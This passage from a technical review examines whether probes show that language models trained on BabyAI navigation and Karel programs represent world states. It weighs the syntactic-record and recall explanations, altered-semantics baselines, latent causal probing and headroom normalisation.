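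In a more extreme test, the researchers also withheld the board layout from both models. They fixed one starting layout, generated 10,000 trajectories from the agent's starting cell to various objects, and trained one model on the actions alone and another on actions and instructions. Because the start never varied, someone who knew where the obstacles were could work out the agent's position from the actions.

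The probe located the agent in 44.0% of cases for the action-only model, compared with 12.1% for repeating the initial state. It also scored 87.1 on whether neighbouring cells were occupied, compared with 50.0. These results suggest that a model can learn some of a room's geometry from action sequences alone. But a probe trained on one fixed map can also learn which cells the agents visit most often, and neither figure accounts for that. An accuracy of 44% is also far from reliable tracking, though this model had a hundredth as many trajectories as the main ones.

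Adding instructions in this setting raised location accuracy to 46.2%, the score for neighbouring object types from 55.8 to 61.3, and the score for colours from 42.4 to 45.1. The paper describes the gaps for types and colours as significantly large, but they are much smaller than those in the main experiment.

### Walking blind

The models can also control the agent, so the researchers tested whether the Missing-State Model could complete tasks, using 108 in GoToLocal and 512 in MiniBossLevel, with a limit of 64 steps. In GoToLocal, it did about as well as the Complete-State Model, averaged over three training runs with different starting weights. In MiniBossLevel, it succeeded less often than the Complete-State Model but far more often than an agent choosing at random. Yun and colleagues show the success rates only in charts, without exact figures.

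The GoToLocal training set leaves out some cases because a million trajectories might otherwise cover much of what can happen in such a simple room. Of the 18 combinations of colour and object type, three never appear in training, another 12 never appear in one particular quarter of the grid, and the remaining three can appear anywhere. The test set has six tasks for each combination, and any object can be in any quarter.

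This is a sensible precaution, but the published averages combine all 108 tasks. Only 18 tasks have a target from the three unseen combinations, so a model that failed all of them could still succeed 83% of the time. The averages therefore can't show that the model generalises to unseen objects.

Yun and colleagues see the navigation results as further evidence that the encoded states matter for choosing actions. An agent that can't see the board does need some record of its progress. To reach a key three cells east and two cells north, for example, it has to stop going east at the right moment. But a model could plan a route from the initial board and count the steps it has completed, which requires much less information than keeping an updated picture of the room. The navigation results can't show which of these the model does.

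### Missing tests and later designs

The BabyAI study has no counterpart to Jin and Rinard's probes for altered meanings of the operations. The random network shows that the probe can't recover the agent's position from just any mixture of the inputs, but this doesn't rule out the syntactic record hypothesis for the trained network. The study also didn't intervene on the network's internal state, whereas Beckmann and colleagues edited the encoded position in a model trained on taxi routes and found that the next move changed to match.

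Yun and colleagues also used only one kind of probe, and the choice of probe can change the result substantially. In *Grid or Nodes?*, McMillen and Yilmaz (2026) tested the memory of FloWM, a video model that receives 70 steps of video of coloured blocks sliding around a room, then only the agent's actions for another 70. With a linear probe that reads one cell of the memory at a time, they recovered 66% of the blocks outside the agent's field of view. With a convolutional probe that reads the whole memory, they recovered 89%, but this probe had more than half as many parameters as FloWM. They conclude that the larger probe computes part of the answer. A BabyAI score of 64.4 or 99.5 likewise depends on both the model and the probe.

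Other researchers have since used similar designs. *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets* (2026) offers a benchmark with a maze task whose sequences deliberately omit the intermediate positions. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (Gupta, Leslie and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the BabyAI experiment, although it uses Rubik's Cubes. Its transformers receive a scrambled cube, with one token per coloured square, followed by the moves of a shortest solution. The intermediate cube states never appear in the sequence. The researchers read the state from the transformers with linear probes, which are less able to compute it themselves, and edit the encoded cube to see whether the next move changes.

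Some of the cube models were trained only to predict moves, while others were also trained to predict the colour of every square after each move. The second group had higher probe accuracy on both sizes of cube, over five training runs each, and its predictions changed more often when the researchers edited the encoded cube. So training only on moves left the state less readable than it could have been in the same architecture. If that carries over to BabyAI, the objects missing from the blindfolded model's activations may be ones it could have encoded but that were of little use in training.

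## Does the model or the probe work out the state?

Every score in the last two sections measures a model and a probe together. Jin and Rinard designed an experiment to separate the model's contribution from the probe's, and later developed a formal theory of when such experiments work.

### The syntactic record hypothesis

The rival explanation that Jin and Rinard set out to exclude is the syntactic record hypothesis, on which the activations merely list the inputs and operations and the probe executes them. As an argument, it runs as follows:

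1. In training, the probe receives the correct state for every vector of activations.
2. The starting grid and the operations so far determine that state.
3. The activations may preserve the grid and the operations, whether or not the model has done anything with them.
4. A probe with enough examples can learn to execute a short list of operations.
5. A probe could therefore score highly even if the model never worked out a state.

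Premises 1 and 2 are true by design. Premise 3 is plausible, because a model that writes a program has to keep track of what it has written. Whether premise 4 is true depends on the probe. A linear probe would interpret programs poorly, since a weighted sum can't easily make the effect of "move" depend on the turns before it. Probes with hidden layers can capture that dependence, so the hypothesis is most worrying for the two MLP probes.

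### Why random labels can't settle it

The usual check on a probe's own contribution comes from research on language. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict the part of speech of English words from the activations of ELMo, a language model. They also gave each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept it fixed. If "dog" drew the adverb tag, every "dog" in the corpus counted as an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these pairings from English, so the probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang call this a control task and define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

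A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its extra capacity mostly helped it memorise the random tags. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer to 10 units, accuracy on the real tags barely changed (97.2%), while selectivity rose to 16.6 points. They concluded that probes with hundreds of hidden units are larger than this task requires. The Karel MLP probes are that large, so the concern applies to them too.

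*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks as a standard baseline. But success on a control task also depends on the representations the probe reads. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, although the paper's other tests had suggested that it learned little by itself. The paper argues that if control accuracy reflected only the probe, the probe should do equally well whatever representations it reads. A probe can memorise a tag for "dog" only if the word is easy to recognise from the activations.

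In Karel, the equivalent control task would give each program state random features. Jin and Rinard object that this would destroy the structure that the syntactic record hypothesis is about. Under the real rules, each state follows from the one before it, so a probe that has learned the effects of five operations can handle programs it wasn't trained on. Random features follow no rule, so a probe would fail to predict them whether it was given a perfect record of the program or the true state. We would therefore expect a large gap between real and random labels whether the model or the probe works out the state, and finding one wouldn't favour either explanation.

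A control can, however, target the particular shortcut that worries researchers. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting a state from a language model's chain of reasoning will succeed. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the chain. The paper therefore includes one control that gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another that shuffles the true labels among those states. Jin and Rinard needed a similar control for program execution, using a task that is unrelated to what the model learned but just as easy for a probe with access to a record of the program.

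### New rules for the same programs

Their solution was to change what the operations mean. They defined two alternative semantics, "flip" and "adversarial":

| Operation in the text | Original effect | Effect under "flip" | Effect under "adversarial" |
|---|---|---|---|
| pickMarker | pick up a marker | pick up a marker | turn right |
| putMarker | put down a marker | put down a marker | turn left |
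| turnRight | turn right | turn left | move |
| turnLeft | turn left | turn right | turn right |
| move | move | move | turn left |

Jin and Rinard reuse the saved activations, starting grids and program tokens, without using the language model again. They execute each program under the new rules to obtain new states, then train a new probe to predict these states from the old activations. They compare the new probe's semantic content with that of the original probe.

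If the activations hold only a record of the operations, the new probe should do as well as the old one, because that record is equally compatible with either set of rules. If they hold the true states, the new probe should score lower, because it has to convert them into states of a world the model never learned about. To keep the comparison fair, the new rules reassign existing effects without adding new ones such as diagonal jumps, and programs still run one operation after another.

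Here is the program from the Karel section under all three sets of rules. The robot starts at (2,3) facing north, with an obstacle at (5,3).

| Step | Operation | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | (2,3), north | (2,3), north | (2,3), north |
| 1 | turnRight | (2,3), east | (2,3), west | (2,4), north |
| 2 | move | (3,3), east | (1,3), west | (2,4), west |
| 3 | putMarker | (3,3), east | (1,3), west | (2,4), south |
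| 4 | move | (4,3), east | (1,3), west | (2,4), east |
| 5 | move | (4,3), east | (1,3), west | (2,4), north |
| 6 | turnLeft | (4,3), north | (1,3), north | (2,4), east |

Under "flip", the robot traces a mirror image of its original path until step 4, when the edge of the grid stops it one cell sooner than the obstacle stops the original robot. Under "adversarial", the robot takes one step and spends the rest of the program turning.

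### What the new probes found

For the current state, the probes had the following semantic content at the end of training. The gaps come from unrounded scores.

| Probe | Original | Flip | Gap | Adversarial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 5.9 | 53.1 | 10.1 |
| 1-layer MLP | 79.1 | 76.7 | 2.3 | 66.7 | 12.4 |
| 2-layer MLP | 82.3 | 80.6 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 6.2 |

All six gaps favour the original rules, and Jin and Rinard reject the syntactic record hypothesis. Their statistical evidence is that, over the second half of training, five of the six gaps grew significantly with the model's accuracy at writing programs. The exception is the adversarial gap for the 2-layer probe (R² = 0.252, p = 0.169). These regressions have the same weakness as the earlier ones. They also report no margin of error for the gaps themselves, which matters for a difference of 1.7 points.

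The timing of the gaps is better evidence. In the middle phase of training, when the model's programs had become varied but were mostly wrong, both gaps were around zero at every program length. They became clearly positive only in the final phase, as accuracy rose. If the new rules were simply harder for any probe, one might expect a gap as soon as the programs were varied. However, all the probes also did worst in the middle phase, and there is little room for a gap when a probe recovers little under any rules.

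### Are the rules equally easy to execute?

The experiment assumes that a probe with only a record could learn all three sets of rules equally well. If the new rules are harder, or if the record contains extra help with the old ones, a gap will appear even when the model has worked out nothing. Jin and Rinard raise both problems in their follow-up paper, *Latent Causal Probing*, and say that the original baselines don't meet the new paper's standard.

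The adversarial rules are harder because all five operations can change the abstract state, and four of them turn the robot. Under the original rules, only "move" and the two turns can change that state, so the marker operations can be ignored.

Neither paper quantifies this, but we can estimate it for random programs. Suppose a guesser knows only the direction the robot faced at the start. After one random operation under the original rules, the best guess is that the direction is unchanged, which is right 60% of the time. Under the adversarial rules, the robot turns left 40% of the time and right 40% of the time, so the best guess is right only 40% of the time. After two operations, the best guess is right 44% of the time under the original rules and 36% under the adversarial rules. The guesser has no access to a language model and still does worse under the adversarial rules.

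The "flip" rules are fairer, since the same three operations matter as before and one of them still moves the robot. However, the output grids in the prompt fit only the original rules, so any help they give with the final and earlier states favours the original probe. In the example, the output grid shows the robot at (4,3) facing north, but the robot ends at (1,3) under the "flip" rules and at (2,4) under the adversarial rules. The probe could still use the output grid under "flip" by reflecting the position, but that takes an extra step and fails near obstacles and edges.

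### Hiding the output grids

The 2024 Karel paper contains a test that removes this help. Jin and Rinard replaced every output grid with an empty one, made the model follow the random reference programs, and trained the probes again. For the current state, the results were:

| Probe | Original | Gap to flip | Gap to adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54.6 | 0.4 | 7.0 |
| 1-layer MLP | 62.3 | 0.1 | 12.2 |
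| 2-layer MLP | 63.8 | 0.2 | 12.5 |

The flip gap almost disappears, while the adversarial gap is about the same for the 1-layer probe and twice as large for the 2-layer probe. The pattern is similar for the state one step back, which is a better target when the programs are random, with flip gaps of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 points, compared with 4.5, 1.9 and 1.7 in the main experiment.

The output grids may therefore have produced most of the flip gap in the main experiment. The test can't prove this, because it changed the programs as well as the prompts. Prompts with empty outputs are also unlike anything in the training text, so the model may not track states normally on them.

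Jin and Rinard reply that "flip" is a demanding comparison. A flipped state is often the true state reflected across the robot's starting axis, so a probe could recover it easily even if the activations held only true states. They add that the linear probe's small gap still grew with the model's accuracy. This is a fair reason not to treat the absence of a large gap as proof that the model only keeps a record and the probe works out the state. But it also means the flip test can hardly distinguish the two explanations, because both predict a small gap.

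The adversarial gap might be due to the difficulty of the rules, since it remains even without the output grids. The paper reports the linear probe's results for one step back separately for each feature. For states reached after one to five operations, the adversarial gap was 9 to 25 points for direction, 1 to 5 points for position, and at most 2 points for the obstacle. Nearly all of the gap therefore comes from direction, and the adversarial rules double the number of operations that can change direction.

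These results also show that the activations preserve something like a record of the operations. In the example, "putMarker" at step 3 leaves the true abstract state unchanged but turns the adversarial robot from west to south. No probe could predict that turn from the true abstract state alone. Yet on random programs with the outputs hidden, the 2-layer probe still reached 77.7 on adversarial states one step back, compared with 82.5 on the true ones. That score would be hard to explain if the activations didn't retain much of the list of operations. The results leave open whether the activations also contain states that the model has worked out.

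### A fairer comparison and a formal argument

In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard ask what a comparison between two sets of rules can prove. They start from a structural causal model, a diagram of which variables influence which others. The rules of the world affect a probe's accuracy through the language model's training text, the answers used to train the probe, and the answers used to test it. Only the effect through the language model's training text is evidence of what the model has learned. This effect is called indirect because the rules act on the probe's accuracy through the model.

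Let acc(A, B) be the expected accuracy when the language model trains on text produced by rules A, while the probe trains and is tested on states produced by rules B. If M is the true set of rules and M′ an alternative, the indirect effect is

acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M).

It measures how much accuracy would be lost if the language model had grown up in a different world and everything else had stayed the same. Measuring it directly means training a second language model. The experiment with alternative semantics measures something cheaper, which requires only a second probe:

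acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′).

The two differences aren't generally equal. Jin and Rinard call M′ a valid baseline if it meets two conditions:

1. acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M). When the model and the probe share the same rules, the alternative rules are at least as easy as the true ones.
2. acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M). When the model and the probe have different rules, reading alternative states from a model of the true world is at least as easy as the reverse.

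The proposition is that if M′ is a valid baseline and the difference acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′) is positive, then the indirect effect, acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M), is also positive, and so is the effect with M and M′ exchanged, acc(M′, M′) − acc(M, M′). By condition 2, acc(M′, M) is no higher than acc(M, M′), so the indirect effect is at least as large as the first difference. By condition 1, acc(M′, M′) is at least as high as acc(M, M), so the exchanged effect is also at least as large as that difference. The published proof also includes the claim that the exchanged effect is at least as large as the original one. This doesn't follow from the conditions, but the proposition holds without it.

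Suppose, as an invented example, that the probe scores 80% on true states and 70% on alternative ones. If condition 2 holds, a probe on a model trained in the alternative world would score at most 70% on true states, so at least 10 points come from what the real model learned. But if the alternative rules are harder to execute, the probe on that other model might also score 80% on true states. The difference between the first two scores would still be 10 points, even though the real model's training contributed nothing. The adversarial rules carry this risk.

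The follow-up experiment fixes both problems. Its main baseline keeps the meanings of the marker operations but changes those of the other three, so that "turn right" means turn left, "turn left" means move and "move" means turn right. The programs are random, with up to 15 operations, and a copy of the input grid replaces each output grid.

Jin and Rinard didn't measure whether the conditions hold. They say the two worlds are clearly symmetric for language modelling, and there are good reasons to agree. Random programs use all the operations equally often, so text from the alternative world is the original text with some names exchanged. Random starting weights don't favour any name, so condition 1 follows. If the baseline swaps just two operations, exchanging their names also turns acc(M, M′) into acc(M′, M), so condition 2 follows too. For the rotation of three operations, condition 2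 also requires left and right to be interchangeable, as they should be on random grids. These arguments hold on average over many training runs, whereas the experiment has one trained model. The conditions could be checked directly, because a second model of this size would take little compute to train.

By the end of training, all three probes did better with the true rules. At program lengths whose results appeared in the training text, the gap was about 12 points for the 1-layer probe and 15 for the 2-layer probe. At other lengths, the gap was only about 4 and 7 points, even though accuracy on the true states was higher. A probe can therefore score higher even when the model contributes less.

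The result also depends on the baseline. Swapping "move" and "turn left" gave nearly the same results as the rotation, but swapping "turn left" and "turn right" gave differences that fluctuated around zero, consistent with the input-only test. Jin and Rinard argue that one positive result from a valid baseline is enough and that a null result refutes nothing. This follows from their proposition, which holds in only one direction. Trying many baselines and keeping the best would still risk false positives, but they tried only three, and two gave clear gaps.

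The positive indirect effect is the best evidence that the Karel activations contain more than an uninterpreted record. It shows only that training on the true world made that world's states easier to read, though, so how much more they contain is unclear. Suppose the activations stored each operation with its usual effect on the robot, without combining the effects. A probe could then execute the true rules more easily than the permuted ones, but it would still have to combine the effects itself. A positive indirect effect doesn't distinguish this case from a model that has worked out the whole state.

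### Floor, ceiling and headroom

The BabyAI study has no alternative rules, but its scores can at least be put on a more meaningful scale. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points. The floor is the best score attainable from a restricted set of information, O, which the researcher chooses to suit the question. The ceiling is the best score attainable from the model's full input, I. The distance between them is the headroom. For a target T, Garg defines the reference points in terms of explained variance (R²), the share of the target's variation that a prediction accounts for:

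floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Var(T | O) is the variation in T that remains once O is known, and E stands for the average over cases. The normalised score is the fraction of the headroom that the probe recovers:

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

One of Garg's examples is the claim that the language model Llama-2 represents where places are. A probe on the largest version of the model predicted the coordinates of places around the world from their names with an R² of 0.91, compared with 0.61 from the spelling of the names alone. With a ceiling of 1, U is (0.91 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61), or about 0.77, so the model adds a good deal. For places in New York City, the same model's probe scored 0.36 and spelling scored 0.33, so U is only 0.04. These names often contain a borough or a number, which accounts for almost all of the probe's score.

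For the blindfolded model, a natural floor is the baseline that repeats the initial board. The ceiling can be set at 100 because, as Yun and colleagues note, the initial layout and the actions determine every later layout. In the single room, this gives:

| Target | Floor | Probe | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's location | 7.4 | 99.5 | 0.99 |
| Types near agent | 39.8 | 75.2 | 0.59 |
| Colours near agent | 23.2 | 75.1 | 0.68 |
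| Types, whole board | 82.2 | 64.4 | −1.00 |
| Colours, whole board | 80.1 | 67.4 | −0.64 |

For example, U for the agent's location is (99.5 − 7.4)/(100 − 7.4). These figures come from an adaptation of Garg's method, whose proofs apply to explained variance. Garg already uses accuracy instead of explained variance for categorical targets such as location. The other four rows use mean average precision, for which U is only a convenient way to compare scores.

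The floor is also too low, because a predictor given only the initial board could do better than copying it, at least by guessing that the agent has moved. Using the network with random weights as the floor barely changes U for location, but lowers it from 0.59 to 0.52 for the types near the agent. The ceiling is also questionable. With the upper bound of 73.0 that Yun and colleagues use for types on the whole board, the ceiling would be below the floor and U would be meaningless.

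A U of −1 means that the probe is as far below the floor as the floor is below the ceiling, not that the activations add nothing to the initial board. Garg discusses a variant that gives the probe both O and the activations and measures the improvement over O alone. Because the initial board and the agent's location are enough to work out almost everything in the single room, this variant would probably give a value near 1 for the whole board, where the ordinary formula gives −1.

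None of these values shows whether the model or the probe works out the agent's location. The ceiling depends on everything in the input, so a perfect record of the starting board and the actions would reach it if the probe could execute the actions. Testing the syntactic record hypothesis in Garg's framework would require a different floor, set by training the same kind of probe directly on the starting grid and the list of actions. Garg does something similar for published language-model probes by measuring what decoders can learn from the raw text with only the probe's own training examples. If a probe trained on the plain record also located the agent 99.5% of the time, the BabyAI score would give no evidence that the transformer had tracked anything. Neither Yun and colleagues nor Jin and Rinard report such a floor, so it isn't known how well their probes could have worked out the state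 from the record alone.

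## Are the states inferred or recalled?

Jin and Rinard's retrieval hypothesis is that the probe recovers only states that the model recalls from its training data. The checks on the probe don't address this hypothesis, because a recalled state is still a real state and even a very simple probe could read it.

### What the model could have memorised

Suppose a researcher tests the model on "turnRight, move, turnLeft", an example from Jin and Rinard. The training text may have included the shorter program "turnRight, move" on the same starting grid. If so, the shorter program's output grid showed the state that the longer program reaches after two operations. A model that had memorised this output could reproduce the state without having learned what either operation does.

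The Karel training text has no two-operation programs, but longer ones can overlap in the same way. For example, adding a final "move" to the six-operation program traced earlier, "turnRight, move, putMarker, move, move, turnLeft", makes a seven-operation program. Its sixth state, with the robot at (4,3) facing north, is the output grid of the original program, which could be in the training text.

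Looking up a whole grid would almost never work, because the starting grids are random and the same program would have to recur on the same layout. Single features are easier to memorise. The robot's direction depends only on its starting direction and the operations, whatever the layout. Five operations allow 5⁶ = 15,625 programs of length six, and with four starting directions that makes 62,500 cases. If all lengths from 6 to 10 are equally common, the training text has 100,000 six-operation programs with five output grids each, or eight outputs per case on average. (Uniform sampling is a safe assumption here. It would give about 6,470 different programs in the test set, and the paper reports 6,473.)

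The average falls to 1.6 outputs per case for seven operations, 0.32 for eight, and about 0.013 for ten. If the model memorised directions, recall should therefore work best at six operations and get worse quickly after that.

### Withholding the short programs

Jin and Rinard guarded against recall by leaving programs of fewer than six operations out of the training text but including them in the tests. The model therefore has no stored answer to retrieve for states reached after one to five operations, and the researchers argue that it must infer whatever it represents about those states.

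These are the probes' accuracies at the end of training, in per cent, for the "current" state:

| Depth | Direction, linear | Direction, 1-layer MLP | Direction, 2-layer MLP | Position, 2-layer MLP | Obstacle, 2-layer MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.7 | 76.7 | 89.1 | 93.3 | 79.5 |
| 2 | 47.9 | 76.4 | 87.3 | 85.7 | 78.2 |
| 3 | 49.8 | 76.7 | 86.8 | 80.3 | 78.5 |
| 4 | 50.5 | 78.8 | 87.3 | 77.3 | 79.4 |
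| 5 | 51.5 | 79.7 | 87.1 | 74.9 | 80.4 |
| 6 | 59.9 | 82.1 | 87.6 | 73.6 | 80.5 |
| 7 | 59.2 | 79.1 | 84.3 | 68.2 | 79.3 |
| 8 | 51.7 | 69.8 | 75.0 | 62.9 | 80.2 |

If the probes depended entirely on recall, they should do no better than guessing up to depth 5 and improve sharply at depth 6. But the 2-layer probe already reads the direction correctly about 87% of the time at depth 5, where knowing only the starting direction would give the right answer about 29% of the time on random programs. The obstacle results are less informative because they barely change with depth and the paper doesn't report how often the robot faces an obstacle.

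### Compounding errors and a bump at depth six

Position accuracy falls steadily, from 93.3% at depth 1 to 74.9% at depth 5 and 62.9% at depth 8. Jin and Rinard take this as a sign of execution, because errors compound when a model updates the state one operation at a time. If the model were recalling states, accuracy would improve at the depths shown in the training text.

But position also becomes harder to guess as a program gets longer. On random programs, guessing that the robot hasn't moved is right at least 80% of the time after one operation and at least 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the time after five. The 2-layer probe closes between 60% and 67% of the gap between these minimum rates and 100% at every depth from 1 to 5, with no clear downward trend. This baseline is rough, since the model's own programs aren't random and contain fewer wasted steps. Still, much of the fall in position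 accuracy could occur because position is harder to guess, without any build-up of errors.

The direction results don't fit compounding errors either, because the 2-layer probe loses only two points between depths 1 and 5. A model that executed the program step by step should accumulate mistakes about direction too. But the model may not need to go step by step, because the final direction depends only on the number of right turns minus the number of left turns, and a transformer's attention can collect information from all the earlier operations at once. A model that did this would still infer the direction from the effects of the turns, but without executing the program in order.

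The evidence for recall is that direction accuracy rises at depth 6, the first depth shown in training. The rise is 8.4 points for the linear probe, 2.4 for the 1-layer probe and 0.5 for the 2-layer probe. Jin and Rinard explain that direction is simple enough for the model to have seen many of the answers before. They suggest that recalled answers are easy to read from the activations, which helps weak probes most, while stronger probes can extract what the model has inferred. The drop in accuracy at depth 8 is also consistent with recall, since there are fewer training examples per case, although longer programs may simply be harder.

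The bump could also come from a state shown in the prompt rather than from memory. No training program stops before its sixth operation, so the trained model probably seldom stopped earlier. Depth 6 would then be the first depth at which many programs reach the state shown in the output grid, and the weaker probes may have improved there because that state was in the prompt. The main experiment can't separate the two explanations, because both predict an improvement at the same depth.

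Jin and Rinard's test with empty output grids removes the answer from the prompt. In that test, the linear probe's flip gap for direction one step back grows from −0.5 points at depth 1 to 3.1 at depth 5, then shrinks to 2.3 at depth 6 and 1.0 at depth 9. The overall flip gap in the main experiment also shrinks beyond depth 5, where they argue that recalled outcomes of the true rules should have widened it. The narrowing is only weak evidence against a large role for recall, because a probe can often convert a true state into a flipped one.

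Their remaining argument is weaker. They expected recall to work better on the random reference programs than on the model's own, because the reference programs are more like the training text, yet the probes scored lower on the reference programs. But random programs are unpredictable, which would lower the scores whether the model recalls the states or infers them.

Jin and Rinard conclude that the model does some retrieval, which "coexists with semantics" in its activations. The depth results make it very unlikely that recall explains everything. It is less certain whether the model recalls anything at all, since the main evidence for recall is a bump that the prompt could also have produced.

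### What the length hold-out leaves open

Marker operations never move or turn the robot, so any six-operation program made up of "turnRight", a later "move" and four marker operations leaves it in the same abstract state as "turnRight, move". There are 240 such programs, and they should account for about 1,500 of the 100,000 six-operation programs in the training text. Their output grids show the abstract state that the hold-out was supposed to hide, though they appear with a longer program.

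A model that had learned to skip the two marker operations could therefore recall the rest. Skipping them would require some generalisation, which is more than pure recall, but the model wouldn't need to have learned what "turnRight" and "move" do separately.

The withheld states are also close to ones the model has seen. One operation moves the robot at most one cell or turns it a quarter turn. The states at depths 1 to 5 all lie between the starting grid and the kind of grid the model saw in training after six operations. A model could estimate them by interpolation, blending the outcomes of similar training programs. For instance, programs that begin with "turnRight, move" tend to leave the robot to the right of where it started, relative to its original direction. A model could associate that opening with a shift to the right without having a rule that "move" advances the robot in the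 direction it faces.

Such a model would approximate the states without retrieving stored answers or following the rules of Karel, so it should do worse on unusual combinations of turns, obstacles and moves. Accuracies of 75% to 90% are compatible with this. A sharper test would remove a particular transition from training at every length, or remove a whole region of the world. Researchers similarly left some openings out of a model's Othello training.

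The BabyAI experiment has no length hold-out, and half of its training cases include late layouts that could show the results of very short runs. In the single room, 36 cells and four directions give 144 starting positions. With three possible movements, there are only 1,296 combinations of a start and two actions. A million training trajectories could include the results of many of these, except where an object blocked the way. The number of combinations triples with each further action, so memorising the results becomes much less plausible for long runs.

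### Different rules behind the same text

If the training text never shows the state after two operations, it isn't obvious that it can teach a model what that state is. Jin and Rinard take up this problem in *Latent Causal Probing*. They consider a training text with a single example, in which the robot puts down a marker and later turns right. Under the ordinary rules, the robot is still in the same cell after "putMarker". But the following rules would explain the example equally well:

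| Operation | Ordinary effect | Alternative effect |
|---|---|---|
| putMarker | Put down a marker | Jump to a random location |
| turnRight | Turn right | Return to the last position, put down a marker, then turn right |

The two sets of rules produce the same final grid but different states after "putMarker". Someone who had only the starting grid, the program and the final grid couldn't tell which set was correct.

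A larger training text would eliminate these alternative rules. About a fifth of the Karel programs end in "putMarker", and if that operation made the robot jump, their output grids would show the robot in random places. Other alternatives can fit any amount of such text. Under one set of rules, the robot stands still for the first five operations, carries out all six on the sixth, and behaves normally from then on. These stand-still rules produce the same output grids as the ordinary ones for every program in the training text. They differ only in the states at depths 1 to 5, which are the ones the hold-out conceals.

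Jin and Rinard use this idea to divide intermediate states into two kinds. They start with a class of candidate rules and keep those that could have generated the training text. A state is bound if all the remaining candidates agree on it, and free if at least two disagree. In symbols, let *e* be a starting grid and a program, and let v_M(*e*) be the intermediate state that the rules M assign to it. The state is free if the remaining candidates include some M and M′ with

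v_M(*e*) ≠ v_M′(*e*)

Which states are free depends on which candidate rules are allowed. The stand-still rules treat the sixth operation differently from the first. Requiring an operation to depend on the present grid and work the same way at every step excludes these rules and leaves far fewer alternatives.

The general question, known in statistics and machine learning as identifiability, is whether the observed data determine the hidden variables behind them. *Beyond the Black Box* (2025) describes a line of research that obtains identifiability by assuming sparsity, roughly that each variable has few connections to others. The paper aims for component-wise identifiability, a guarantee that each concept recovered from a model is equivalent to one of the true hidden variables. In Karel, the assumption that operations work the same way at every step would play a role similar to that of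 the sparsity assumption.

Nobody gives a transformer this assumption explicitly. If its activations encode the ordinary states at depths 1 to 5, its architecture and training must favour the ordinary rules over alternatives that fit the data equally well. This preference is an inductive bias, a tendency to generalise in one way when the data allow several. The existence of such alternatives also limits what the mediation analysis described earlier can show, because that method needs an alternative world that would have produced different training text. The stand-still rules produce the same text and therefore the same language model.

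### Training the probe on one kind and testing it on the other

A probe trained on free states has another problem, because the researcher supplies the answers that the training text left open. Jin and Rinard therefore also trained probes on one kind of state and tested them on the other. In the follow-up experiment described earlier, they counted states at depths 6 to 10 as bound and those at depths 1 to 5 and 11 to 15 as free.

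The table gives approximate results at the end of training. The gap is the difference between accuracy on the true states and accuracy under the main set of altered rules.

| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | Name in the paper | Accuracy, 1-layer and 2-layer MLP | Gap, 1-layer and 2-layer MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound | Bound | Deductive knowledge | 48%, 51% | 12, 15 points |
| Free | Free | Inductive knowledge | 52%, 58% | 4, 7 points |
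| Bound | Free | Inductive bias | Charts only | Positive |
| Free | Bound | Deductive bias | Charts only | Positive |

The third row matters most for the retrieval hypothesis. A probe trained on bound states has never received the correct state for a depth below 6. If the model encoded the shallow states according to the stand-still rules, or in a format unrelated to the one it uses for deeper states, the probe should misread them. By the end of training, the gap was significantly positive for all three probes, including the linear one. So some of what a probe learns about bound states carries over to free ones, and more carries over under the true rules than under the altered ones. For the fourth row, the researchers add that the 1-layer probe had a substantially larger gap than the 2-layer probe, so the more powerful probe didn't always transfer better.

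This is better evidence of inference than the depth results alone, but the test of free states is easier than it sounds. If all program lengths from 1 to 15 are equally common, about 81% of the free states come from the first five operations. Guessing that the robot hasn't moved would give the right position for at least 46% of the free states, compared with about 19% of the bound ones. This probably explains why accuracy was higher on free states even though the gap was smaller. It also means we can learn little from the combined result about programs longer than any in training, which would be the harder test.

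The distinction between bound and free states is also less sharp than it sounds. Jin and Rinard assume that the model saw every combination of starting grid and program because the training set was so large. They report a million samples, of which about 200,000 would have ten operations. There are 9.8 million possible ten-operation programs, so at least 98% of them were missing from the training set, even ignoring differences in the starting grid. The state at depth 10 is therefore usually bound only if we assume that an operation works the same way in new programs as in old ones. A model that encodes such a state correctly has probably generalised too, even though Jin and Rinard class the result as deductive.

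Jin (2024) brings these experiments together in a doctoral thesis, *On the Acquisition of Formal Semantics in Statistical Models of Language*, and concludes that language models are "latent concept learners", able to discover the hidden variables behind their training text. The Karel results support this for states a few operations from the start, where the text leaves several possibilities open and the activations favour the ordinary one. They don't establish that the model has a separate rule for each operation, which it could apply to a step it has never encountered.

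## Can a model infer transitions it never saw?

Jin and Rinard kept the outcomes of short programs out of the Karel training text, but not the steps that made up those programs. A model that had learned each step separately, like entries in a table, could still work out an unfamiliar run by looking up one step after another. A harder test withholds one of the steps. If the other steps and some regularity of the world determine the missing one, a model that has learned the regularity can infer it, while a model that has only memorized the other steps cannot.

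### What makes a missing transition inferable

In the background section, a right turn determined a missing left turn because the two actions are inverses, meaning each undoes the other in every state. Likewise, if "left" and "right" are inverses in a world with numbered states, the transition (1, left, 2) determines (2, right, 1).

The same can happen with two moves that commute, which means that their order makes no difference. Suppose that training on a grid includes three transitions:

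- North from (1,1) leads to (1,2).
- East from (1,2) leads to (2,2).
- East from (1,1) leads to (2,1).

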